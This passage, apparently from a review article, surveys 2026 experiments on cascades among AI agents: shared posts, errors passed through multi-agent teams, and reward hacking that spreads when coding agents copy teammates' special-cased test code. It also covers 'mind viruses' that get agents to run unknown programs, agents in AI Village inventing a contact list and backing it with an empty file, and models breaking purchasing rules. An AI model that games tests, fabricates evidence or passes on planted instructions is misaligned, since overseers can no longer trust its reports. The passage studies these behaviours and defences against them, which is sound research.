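A simpler method would average the measured curves into a single curve, giving the probability of sharing for each fraction of contacts who share, and apply it to every agent. On the hub network, this average curve predicts a global cascade from a seed of 1% or less for all four posts, whereas the full calculation gives 4% to 13%. The average gives every number of contacts equal weight, however few agents have that number. Agents with ten or more contacts therefore account for 94% of the average, though they are only 11% of the population. These agents need a smaller fraction of their contacts to share before they do, which lowers the predicted seed.

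That method is easy to beat, so Baumann and Starnini also weighted the average by how many agents have each number of contacts, or by how often a cascade reaches those agents. Averaged over seed sizes and the twelve combinations of post and network, the predicted final size was off by 14% of the population with the plain average and by 9% and 8% with the weighted ones, though no version was accurate in every case.

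Predictions from the curve for the largest group, 155 contacts, were usually worse. Reading the curve as a fraction implies that one sharer among three contacts is more than enough to make an agent share, so every post is predicted to spread through every network from even the smallest seed. If the curve is read as a count, an agent needs to see a dozen or more sharers, which is impossible with only three contacts, and almost nothing is predicted to spread.

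The plain average has no standard correction because it usually overestimates a cascade but can also underestimate one. For the gun-rights post on the sparse network, it gives 0.45 instead of 0.82 when a third of contacts have shared, so it fails to predict that cascade, with an error of up to half the population. The average is exact if all agents have the same number of contacts, and its error grows as those numbers become more unequal.

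This raises a question about the network experiments on conventions by Passaro and colleagues, which assumed that hubs and agents with few contacts respond in the same way. The assumption seems safe there because agents met one partner at a time and the prompt didn't include how many contacts they had. It would fail if agents could see how many of their contacts used each word.

### How hard a test this was

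Baumann and Starnini say that the agreement between live agents and the measured curve is expected. Each decision depended only on the post, the number of contacts and the number of sharers, and the measurement used identical prompts. Running the live population therefore amounts to drawing from the measured probabilities. The match confirms that the cascade theory works on these networks and that 200 queries give a precise enough estimate, but it is weak evidence that AI agents in general are predictable.

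The predictions didn't match the live results perfectly. The post about the police spread slightly earlier than predicted, and on both random networks the live results were closer to the plain average than to the full calculation. Small errors in the curve could explain these differences, since cascades amplify such errors near a tipping point.

The study used one model, one prompt and four posts. The whole sparse-network result depends on the strong response to the gun-rights post, and nobody has checked whether that response holds when the wording changes. The study's networks also had few triangles, in which three agents are all connected to each other. Real social networks have many, which makes the theory less accurate for them.

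El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, tested prediction in a harder setting. Their agents had personas, wrote short messages giving a reason for their view, and read messages from contacts labelled friendly or unfriendly. There were too many possible messages to tabulate, so the researchers fitted a formula to the changes of opinion in some groups and tested it on new questions. For groups of 32 agents, it predicted an agent's next opinion with an accuracy of 75% to 86%, on a scale where assuming no change scores 50%. Accuracy fell to between 61% and 77% when it forecast eight rounds from the initial opinions alone. For one of the four language models, Gemma 3n, this eight-round forecast on new random networks was at most one percentage point more accurate than a forecast that ignored who was linked to whom.

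Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because reruns with identical agents, questions and links often ended differently. A forecaster can at best predict how often each outcome occurs. The formula did this well, with an average error of 3 to 5 percentage points in the share of each type of outcome. But El and colleagues fitted it to agents already in groups, which is less useful than testing one agent before deployment. Their agents also saw only the latest round of messages.

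### Memory, tools, mixed models and new prompts

*Memory* invalidates the formula for F, which treats each decision as independent. An agent that independently shares with probability 0.2 at each of five exposures has a 0.67 probability of sharing at least once. If it remembers and repeats its first answer, that probability stays at 0.2. Flint and colleagues' lookup tables show that researchers can measure agents with memory if the memory is very small. With two words and five remembered meetings, there are 1,365 possible memories. Remembering ten meetings would raise that to 1.4 million, and using ten words with five meetings would raise it to ten billion. In the version of the study published in 2026, agents could also add short justifications. Larger groups still became more predictable, but the justifications made responses harder to tabulate.

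None of these experiments gave the agents tools. A buying agent that can open the invoice responds to its contents as well as to its colleagues, so the measurement would have to include what the invoice says. Agents that search the web and find the same misleading page would also make mistakes together, and a calculation that assumes independent decisions would not account for this.

A group that mixes models needs at least one response curve per model. That is enough if agents see only a count, but probably too little if they read one another's arguments. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models by having each label texts, showing it the answer and explanation of a peer that disagreed, and measuring how far its answer shifted. The shift depended more on the listener than on the speaker, but it also depended on the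 pairing. Compared with hearing from a copy of itself, GPT-OSS 20B was 17% to 79% less swayed by other models, and Llama 70B was 13% to 27% more swayed. A model's consistency was a poor guide to how well it resisted persuasion. Gemma 27B gave the same answer every time on 99.95% of the texts in a sarcasm test, yet was the most easily persuaded. Mixed groups can still be partly predictable. In a group of 64 agents, half on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the formula of El and colleagues was about 80% accurate for the next opinion and just under 70% over eight rounds.

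*Prompts* can change the curve even when the model stays the same. De Marzo and colleagues found a strong preference for "yes" over "no", so they used letters instead. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a related experiment in which agents accepted a wrong answer more often when it came from "scientists" or "judges" than from "kids" or "chatbots". A platform would need to measure the curve again if it replaced "2 of 10 contacts" with "popular in your network" or updated its model.

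How often an operator can repeat the measurements depends mainly on how many contacts the hubs have. Two million queries would be enough to run at least 400 live cascades on the denser network, where 1,000 agents with five contacts each make at most 5,000 decisions per cascade. But no agent on the random networks had more than 18 contacts, and measuring every case up to 18 contacts takes only 34,200 queries. After an update, an operator could start with the cases that contribute most to the reproduction number. For the gun-rights post on the sparse network, the responses to one sharer among two contacts and one among three account for nine-tenths of that number, and rechecking both takes 400 queries.

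## Experiments on how errors spread through teams of AI agents

Agents can get a task wrong when they answer questions or write code, unlike when they share posts or settle on a letter. When one agent makes a mistake, the next may correct it or build on it. Three studies from 2026 followed errors through small teams. In one, nearly every agent ended up with the error. In another, errors shrank each time one agent passed its work to the next. In the third, the damage depended mostly on how many agents received the error at the start.

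### Compounding and amplification

A long task can fail often even if no error spreads from one agent to another. Suppose five buying agents each handle one step of an order, and each gets its step right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, 77% of orders come out right (0.95⁵). With twenty steps, 36% do. This compounding raises the failure rate smoothly as steps are added, with no threshold.

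In amplification, one error makes others more likely. An agent enters $40 instead of $14, a second agent sets the shop's selling price from that figure, a third cuts the order, and a fourth writes to the supplier to complain. A fifth agent that checks the entry against these documents finds that they all agree. Errors rarely compound among very reliable agents, but these agents can still amplify the occasional error that gets in.

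Researchers can't tell from a team's final accuracy whether agents amplified earlier errors or introduced new ones at a steady rate. In the news-rewriting experiment by Hammond and colleagues, for example, a loss of about 6% of the remaining facts at each rewrite would be enough to explain the whole decline. To see amplification, a researcher has to introduce a known error, or choose one the team made, and follow it from agent to agent.

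### An outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues, whose equation for the spread of errors appeared earlier, built teams of three or four agents with six software frameworks. LangChain and MetaGPT pass work from one agent to the next, CrewAI and LangGraph route it through a coordinator, and AutoGen and Camel let all agents read one conversation. In the first agent's instructions, the researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved. They then recorded which agents used the notice, excluding those that mentioned it only to reject it.

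By the end, every agent had adopted the notice in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% had in LangChain. Coverage, the share of agents affected, rose one agent at a time in teams arranged in a line. In the other teams, it jumped once the coordinator passed on the notice or it appeared in the shared conversation. Including reviewers in the teams did not reliably stop the spread.

The notice reached the whole team when it started with the coordinator, but when it started with a worker, it affected only 16% of the team in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. Both figures are below 25%, the share that one agent makes up in a team of four, so either the count leaves out the worker that first received the notice or that worker often failed to include the notice in its own output.

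Developers train language models to follow such instructions, so the seeded agent had little reason to doubt the notice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about claims presented as authoritative than about an agent's own mistakes.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as work builds on them. Teams that received a correction at step 2 had produced 1.0 rounds of affected work by then, compared with 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. These figures measure how much work needs fixing, which almost has to grow with time, but not whether a late correction is more likely to fail.

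### Fitted values and the threshold

To estimate the passing probability b and the recovery rate d, Xie and colleagues switched to a random codeword as the seed. An agent counted as affected only if its output contained the exact codeword. Five agents exchanged messages for five rounds, and the researchers ran each layout 20 times. The spectral radius and growth factor below follow from the fitted values and the paper's definitions of the layouts.

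| Layout | b | d | Spectral radius ρ | Growth per round | Coverage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised (two-way star) | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | × 2.34 | 100% |
| Decentralised (everyone reads everyone) | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | × 2.46 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | × 0.995 | 92% |
| Chain with random return links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.73 | × 0.98 to × 2.45 | 82% |

Recovery is close to zero in every layout, presumably because an agent has no reason to correct a meaningless codeword. A small seed grows if bρ exceeds d, so with recovery this low, a team with loops is above the threshold unless its agents almost never pass the codeword on. For the decentralised team to stay below the threshold, b would have to be under 0.6%, but the fitted value is 37%.

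No team in the study was seen to cross the threshold. The star and the decentralised team were far above it. Faster recovery alone could not have brought them below it, because bρ is 1.34 in one and 1.48 in the other, while d, a probability, cannot exceed 1. Testing the threshold would mean lowering b in steps until the codeword stops spreading. It would also take a bigger team, since a seed that more than doubles each round fills a team of five in about two rounds.

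The one-way chain confirms that the threshold cannot show whether a team without loops is safe. The chain's connection matrix contains only forward links, so ρ is 0 and the formula predicts that the error will slowly fade, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The LangChain and MetaGPT teams also pass work only forwards, so by the same formula they should have been safe from the outdated notice. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

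The fitted curves follow the data closely, but each has two adjustable numbers and only four points to match. A bigger problem is that b ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 across layouts, so it isn't a fixed property of an agent, and an operator who rearranges a team would have to measure it again. An agent that reads several colleagues may give each of them less attention. At b = 0.37, an agent with four affected colleagues has an 84% chance of picking up the codeword in a round, close to the 92% for a chain agent with only one. The paper doesn't name the model behind its agents, so it is hard to judge how current models would compare.

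### Chains in which errors shrank

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that later agents in a chain reduced errors. They tested chains of two or three agents on prompts covering ten topics, including photosynthesis, blockchain and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. A program split every answer into separate claims and compared them with reference facts. It then combined the result with a language model's judgement and averaged everything into a hallucination score from 0 (no unsupported claims) to 1.

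Over 500 runs, the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two and from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three. The researchers also matched claims from one answer to the next and found that the next agent corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, left 21% unchanged, deleted 11% and made 7% worse. Most of the rest were true claims that the next agent distorted or needlessly removed.

Some of this improvement may come from the order of the models rather than from correction. GPT-5.3's average score across these runs is 0.418, the same as the average for the first position, and LLaMA-3-70B's is 0.272, the same as the score for the third. Evidently GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third. If LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, scores would fall between the first and third positions even with agents that ignored one another.

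A further comparison ran the three models in all six orders. Chains ending with LLaMA had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, those ending with DeepSeek 0.286 and 0.304, and those ending with GPT-5.3 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it wrote last, compared with 0.42 when it wrote first. Reading two earlier answers seems to cut its score by about a fifth, a smaller improvement than the drop of more than a third in the main runs.

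The study's design included chains of five and seven agents to test whether errors level off or rebound, but the paper reports results only for chains of two and three. The result closest to a rebound came from the order LLaMA, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek, which ended at 0.304. Jamshidi and colleagues think later rewriting made a sound first answer worse, but they give no intermediate scores for that order.

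In chains of three agents, accuracy, measured as agreement with the reference facts, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 even as hallucination scores improved, because later agents removed correct details along with doubtful ones. The hallucination score is an average over the remaining claims, so an agent can improve it by saying less. A single agent was more accurate, at 0.792, and one that could consult retrieved documents was more accurate still.

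### Predicting a team's response from its agents' responses

Neither study could say in advance how much damage a given error would do to a given team. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, attempted this with a method called REPA. A team answers the same question twice, once normally and once with an error in what one or more agents read. A judge model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. The scores run from 0 to 1 and cover four kinds of error: false facts, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance. From many such pairs, REPA fits two relations for each agent:

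change in input = A × (changes in everything the agent was sent)

change in output = M × (change in input)

A and M are tables rather than single numbers because one kind of error can turn into another. REPA predicts the effect on the final answer by taking the measured change where the error enters, multiplying it through the agents in the order they act, and adding up the contributions from all routes to the end. For example, suppose there is only one kind of error and a coordinator's output changes by 0.8. Two workers each pass on half of that change, and a final writer passes on 0.6 of the change it receives from each worker. Each route contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the final answer changes by 0.48.

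For the whole team, this amounts to multiplying by

I + W + W² + … + W^L

where W combines A and M for every link, and L is the number of links in the longest route. If a team works in loops, REPA treats each round as a new set of steps, so the sum always ends. This avoids the difficulty with one-way chains. The spectral radius of W is 0 for every team, but the sum still gives the amount of error that gets through.

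Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models, with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters, in six workflows: a line, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, repeated feedback and a mesh. The main tests used questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table compares REPA with three simpler methods that relate the initial error directly to the final answer. The rank correlation is 1 if a method puts the test conditions in exactly the right order of severity. Each range covers the three models.

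| Method | Rank correlation | Average error in the predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| One factor for everything | 0.04–0.27 | 0.27–0.29 |
| One factor per kind of error | 0.09–0.44 | 0.26–0.28 |
| Direct regression across all kinds | 0.36–0.58 | 0.25–0.26 |
| REPA | 0.83–0.85 | 0.22–0.24 |

REPA is far better than the other methods at ranking risks but only slightly better at estimating how serious each one is. An average error of 0.22 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. On a benchmark of ten subjects, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and the average error from 0.02 to 0.49, so a method that ranks the risks correctly may still badly misjudge their severity.

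Some of REPA's lead in ranking probably comes from using information about where each error entered. The simpler methods lacked this information and fit one rule to errors from every entry point. The entry point had a large effect: accuracy fell by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points across the workflows when one agent received a false fact, and by 16 to 27 points when every agent that read the common input received it. In the second case, the 14-billion-parameter model's mesh dropped from 38% correct to 8%, but its feedback workflow only from 34% to 28%. The largest model was the most accurate before the error and still lost 21 to 33 points in every workflow.

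A false fact in the common input reaches many agents at once, so the large drops could have happened even if no errors spread between agents. The small drops after one agent's error are better evidence about cascades, and they suggest that these teams absorbed most single errors.

REPA also fits its relations separately for each model and workflow, using runs of the complete team, so it predicts how an already observed team will handle new questions. Nobody has shown that relations measured in a debate would work in a hierarchy, which a designer would want to know before building one. The scoring was not fully blind either, because the judge was given a description of the introduced error and told not to treat it as evidence.

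### Finding and repairing a faulty agent

An agent that produces bad output may only be passing on errors from earlier agents. To find the source, REPA measures the decline in each agent's work, subtracts the part explained by declines in earlier agents' work, and picks the agent with the largest remainder. Yu and colleagues tested this on teams of agents running the 14-billion-parameter model, disabling one agent so that it returned a placeholder instead of an answer. REPA identified the disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose work had changed most. The false-positive rate was 5% for REPA and 23% for the simpler method.

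In a repair test, each method could restore one agent's original instructions. REPA's choice raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of healthy teams. This is a strong result, but the problem was narrow. The faults were missing work, which is easier to recognise than a plausible false claim. REPA also needed a healthy run of the same question for comparison, and an operator who already had one would have less need of the repair.

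REPA also helped choose which agent should receive retrieved documents. Giving them to that agent alone raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Giving them to every agent used far more tokens. Compared with giving them to one agent, accuracy was slightly higher on the smallest model, clearly higher on the middle one, and lower on the largest.

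### When teams correct and when they amplify

Much of the difference between the first two studies is probably due to whether the next agent could check an error. A model trained on text about photosynthesis can recognise a false statement about it, and agents in the hallucination chains corrected about a third of the tracked claims at each handover. In the second study, agents couldn't tell from their training whether a company had moved a data source, and a random codeword can't be wrong. The fitted recovery rate in that study was at most 2.5% a round. The two studies measured correction differently, but the gap is large. The agents' tasks also differed, as the first group rewrote earlier answers while the second built on earlier work. A team of buying agents could resemble either group, depending on whether its members check the invoices.

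Layout affected the outcome in two of the studies, though neither supports a simple ranking of layouts. A coordinator spread the notice to everyone but also stopped most of what came from workers. The mesh did badly when all its agents received the same false fact, while a feedback loop did fairly well. Loops can in theory let errors circulate, but they also give agents more chances to correct them.

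None of the three studies isolated the effect of *shared models*. The best clue comes from a test in which one model revised its own answer and lowered its hallucination score from 0.418 to 0.371. If that model was GPT-5.3, as the starting score suggests, it gained less from its own draft than from two drafts by other models, which lowered its score to about 0.33. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a comparison by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, so a second opinion from a different model is not fully independent.

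Mixing models doesn't prevent amplification either. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Claude created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people kept telling them there was no list.

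Reid and colleagues also blame *handovers in ordinary prose*, because a receiving agent may fill a gap with a guess. In their example, a travel assistant's message leaves out the departure airport, and the booking agent assumes the head office's city. A form with an empty field would have made it stop and ask. None of the three spread experiments compared prose with forms, and the codeword test excluded paraphrase by counting only exact copies. Forms should help most with missing information and less with wrong values, since a price field would still accept $40 in place of $14.

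## Experiments on how cheating spreads between AI agents

Agents in the experiments on errors had little reason to doubt the claims they passed on, but an agent whose instructions forbid cheating has a reason not to copy it. One form of cheating is reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. For example, a coding agent might write a program that returns the answer a test expects without solving the problem.

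*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat. Vaid fixed each design and analysis in writing beforehand. The experiments used 20,111 agents on six commercial models, counting an agent once for every round it worked. Four in five of these agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, so the results below are for that model unless another is named.

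The problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which took ordinary programming problems and changed one expected answer in each set of tests. In one problem, the program must count the numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, there are two (12 and 18), but the altered test requires an answer of three, so correct code always fails it. Vaid told agents not to change the tests or write special cases for them, and to write ABORT and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could either abort or submit correct code and fail.

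### From 7% to 94%

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams of 4 and 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The record was empty in the first round, yet 33% of agents cheated. Most of that increase seems to come from one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68.

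Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents were not randomly assigned to these groups. If a problem is easy to cheat on, the record will contain more cheats and more of its readers will cheat, whether or not they are copying. But Vaid also planted the same cheat in records and compared agents that differed only in what they saw. When the cheat was labelled "accepted", 96% still cheated.

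Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test.

The first cheat has by far the largest effect, which looks more like simple contagion than a threshold rule. Extra cheats add less than they would if each had an independent chance of swaying the agent. For GPT-5.6-terra, independence would put the cheating rate at 89% after three cheats, but the observed rate was 68%. The likely reason is that the cheats all offer much the same method, so an agent that isn't swayed by the first usually isn't swayed by the third.

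Whether agents copy a cheat also depends on its form. In one comparison, agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. The 94% result therefore applies to the kind of cheats these agents write themselves.

### Labels, a reviewer and warnings

An accepted cheat in the record could influence agents that read it both through its label, which suggests that the team permits cheating, and through its code, which supplies a method that works. Both seem to matter. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. The label therefore had a clear effect, but most agents still copied the cheat after reading that it had been punished. A note stating that the test was faulty reduced cheating from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to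 81% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Vaid next replaced the automatic labels with a second agent that reviewed the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. However, the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that read it went on to cheat. Vaid did not test what happens if the rejected code is deleted.

Warnings from honest agents worked better, but their effect depended on where they appeared and how the cheat was labelled. A note placed in the record above an honest agent's code did almost nothing (78 of 84 agents cheated, against 81 without it). When the cheat had no label, a team chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In a direct comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a chat warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did after the same warning about one labelled as accepted. With one unlabelled cheater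 in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Cheating also carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started the first problem with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The carryover seems to depend on the conversation staying in the agent's context, so starting each task in a new conversation should remove most of it, provided the new agent doesn't read a record full of old cheats.

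### One cheater among 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from a single agent. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without labels. Some networks were clustered, meaning that an agent's neighbours were also one another's neighbours, and others were random, so this was seldom the case. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round. Another 64 planted agents always submitted correct code, which failed the faulty test, and either stayed silent or posted warnings. The remaining 191 agents were live.

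On the first of two problems, the share of live agents that cheated rose every round, from 11% to 30% three rounds later. Warnings held it to 12%. Cheating reached 34% in random networks and 26% in clustered ones, but Vaid notes that the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although those networks also had a planted cheater. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks therefore comes from one programming problem and, judging by the counts of agents, from only four networks without warnings.

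The planted cheater can't explain most of the 11%. At that point only its six neighbours, 3% of the 191 agents, had seen a cheat, so the other eight percentage points must have come from agents with no cheating neighbour. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes "accidental mutation", in which an agent starts to misbehave without an example, from contagion, which needs both exposure and adoption. Most of the first-round cheating was mutation. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, but none did with an empty record, which suggests that seeing those failures led agents to cheat. The later growth therefore had perhaps twenty starting points per network, so the experiment is weak evidence about what one cheater could do alone.

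### Tipping point or steady growth?

Across all rounds, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A lone cheater has six neighbours, of which about 4.5 are live agents. If each copies with a probability of 0.44, the cheater would lead roughly two others to cheat, a reproduction number of about 2. Growth slows as cheaters multiply because they increasingly share neighbours. In a random network with these rates, cheating would rise from 11% to 34% in three rounds, close to the observed 30%, and then level off just below 40%. This calculation is not an independent test, because the 44% comes from the same networks, but it shows that ordinary copying is enough to explain the growth without a sudden jump.

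This experiment is not enough to show a tipping point. Vaid varied neither the number of planted cheaters nor how readily agents copied, so the experiment could not locate a threshold. The planted cheater also stayed until the end, so it is unclear whether cheating would have persisted without it. On the first problem, agents cheated even without an example, so the honest state was not stable to begin with. The difference between the two problems is consistent with a threshold at a reproduction number of 1, with the first problem above it and the second below, but agents may instead have been unwilling or unable to cheat on the second.

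The neighbour comparison doesn't establish causation by itself either, because nobody assigned agents to have cheating neighbours after the first round. Both cheating and cheating neighbours were more common in later rounds, in networks without warnings and on the first problem, so a comparison that pools these cases would show a gap even if agents ignored one another. Comparing the planted cheater's neighbours with everyone else in the first round would have been cleaner, because Vaid chose the cheater's position in advance. The evidence that exposure causes cheating comes from the planted records.

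A second experiment with random assignment also suggests that peers influence cheating, but its average effect was smaller. People who break rules may choose friends who also do, which makes it hard to tell whether their friends influenced them. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning one of three scripted teammates to each of 420 teams of three agents. One said that it had cheated and that "everyone does it", one said that it had reported the faulty test, and one stayed silent. Across seven models, 66% of agents cheated with the cheating teammate, 56% with the honest one and 63% with the silent one.

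The rates behind these averages varied widely between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time with a silent teammate, 98% with a cheating one and 45% with an honest one. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and GPT-5.6-sol always did, whatever the teammate said. Most of the GPT-5.6-sol agents had written the expected answer into their code before the teammate spoke, and contagion can only appear in agents whose behavior is not already settled.

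### A threshold in chains of coding agents

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a threshold in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small open models by trial and error until the models learned to fool the tests, then used them as the first agents in chains. Each later agent saw k passing solutions to other tasks, wrote its own solutions, and handed those that passed the tests to the next agent.

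Let x be the share of cheats among the solutions handed on. When x is small, an agent sees one cheat among its k examples with a probability of about kx. Let θ be the probability that it then cheats successfully, and u the probability that it passes the tests when it has seen no cheats. The next share is then about kxθ/u, which gives a reproduction number of

R = kθ/u

Skilled agents slow the spread, because their honest solutions dilute the cheats. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks it solved at most half the time, R was 3.4 (95% interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the cheats came with comments justifying them, and below 1 when they didn't. Over the full set of tasks, R was below 1 with or without the comments, and cheating died down.

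Hu and colleagues then mixed genuine solutions into the hard-task chains. By their formula, R should fall to 1 when genuine solutions make up about 53% of the candidates to be handed on. Cheating grew when they added none, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. With only three chains at each setting, the results don't locate the threshold precisely, but they are the best evidence so far that there is a threshold for whether rare cheats multiply among agents. A tipping point with hysteresis would require cheating, once common, to survive conditions that prevent it from taking hold when rare, and nobody tested this.

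In the formula, a reviewer that removes cheats multiplies R by how often it passes cheats relative to other solutions. If R is 3.4, the reviewer must pass cheats less than 29% as often as other solutions to bring R below 1. Vaid's reviewer was far stricter than that, but its rejections changed only the label on a solution, so later agents could still read the rejected code. Hu and colleagues' reviewers blocked most cheats from delivery, but they also rejected some genuine solutions.

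### Harmful ideas that spread poorly

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion about ideas that lead an agent to pass them on, which they call mind viruses. They used a language model to rewrite candidate messages over many generations and kept those that spread best. The themes ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people.

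In teams of six coding agents, the AI-supremacy message spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless messages generally spread more easily. When the first agent could reach only one teammate, few messages spread beyond that teammate.

A second set-up paired agents for short conversations and wiped their memory afterwards, so a message survived only in files. Messages that told agents to perform an action, such as running an unknown program, kept spreading over many hops. Agents passed the message on 55% of the time when it was in the file that held their standing instructions, which is enough for the number of carriers to grow if each meets two others. When the message was in any other file, the rate was only 17%, mostly because agents never tried to pass it on. Giving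 agents a task also reduced the spread, since they focused on the task and forgot the message.

Adding a short warning about mind viruses to an agent's standing instructions protected it almost completely, even against messages evolved to defeat the warning. On a copy of a social network for agents, the same search found no text message that spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reads the study as showing that such risks are easy to mitigate for now, but adds that the results may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise in a real population.

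A forbidden shortcut probably spreads so much better than a message designed to be contagious because it helps an agent finish its own task. An agent that keeps failing a test can use code that passes, whereas a manifesto distracts it from the work. The agent that cheats also doesn't have to try to spread its code, because the shared record publishes it automatically, while a mind virus spreads only if each new host decides to send it. The text of a mind virus also looks suspicious, and several models refused it as a worm, whereas a special case in a program looks like ordinary code.

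Impossible tasks may be the most important factor in whether agents cheat. According to Redwood Research, the agents that looked for ways to cheat in a July 2026 incident at OpenAI had usually received such tasks by accident.

The difference in warnings is harder to explain away. Every agent in Vaid's experiments had the rule against special cases in its instructions, and most still copied an accepted cheat. Unlike that rule, the warning against mind viruses described how the influence works. Nobody has tried a similar warning for cheating, such as telling agents that teammates' accepted code may contain cheats and that acceptance doesn't excuse copying them.

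### Which models copy

Vaid's results make Claude look resistant and OpenAI's models susceptible, but Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse. These are their results for agents that saw ten solutions from a model trained to cheat, which had mostly learned to add a file that makes failed tests count as passed:

| Model | Cheated on the first attempt | Cheated later, if the first attempt failed |
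|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25% |

The second column covers only agents that failed at first and then saw the test results, so the two columns can't be compared directly. Still, GPT-5.5's cheating rises from almost none to a quarter of cases once it has feedback, and the models' ranking changes within a single study. Vaid's agents could run the tests as they worked, so their situation is closer to the second column.

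The studies also tested different versions of Claude Opus. Opus 5 copied far less on the first attempt than Opus 4.7 did, and Vaid used the later Opus 5.5. Vaid's instructions forbade cheating and gave agents an alternative to it, whereas Hu and colleagues' agents had no rule against cheating and saw examples from other tasks. Such differences in wording can have a large effect. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on one set of problems by telling it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. But wording is unlikely to explain why Opus 5.5 didn't cheat in Vaid's study, because it also didn't cheat in Ozer and colleagues' study, where the instructions didn't ban special cases.

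Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve models the same purchasing rule and found that compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. Neither benchmark results nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's compliance rate. The models also changed their behavior when they learned that another agent had been fined or had escaped an audit.

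## Simulations of AI agents investing in one market

AI agents that invest in the same market can set off a cascade through prices alone. Many investors follow rules that make them sell after a loss. When prices fall, some of these investors sell, which pushes prices lower and triggers sales by others. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), which simulates this loop among AI agents, reports that formulas of this kind, known as portfolio insurance, governed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares before the crash of October 1987.

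### When forced selling feeds itself

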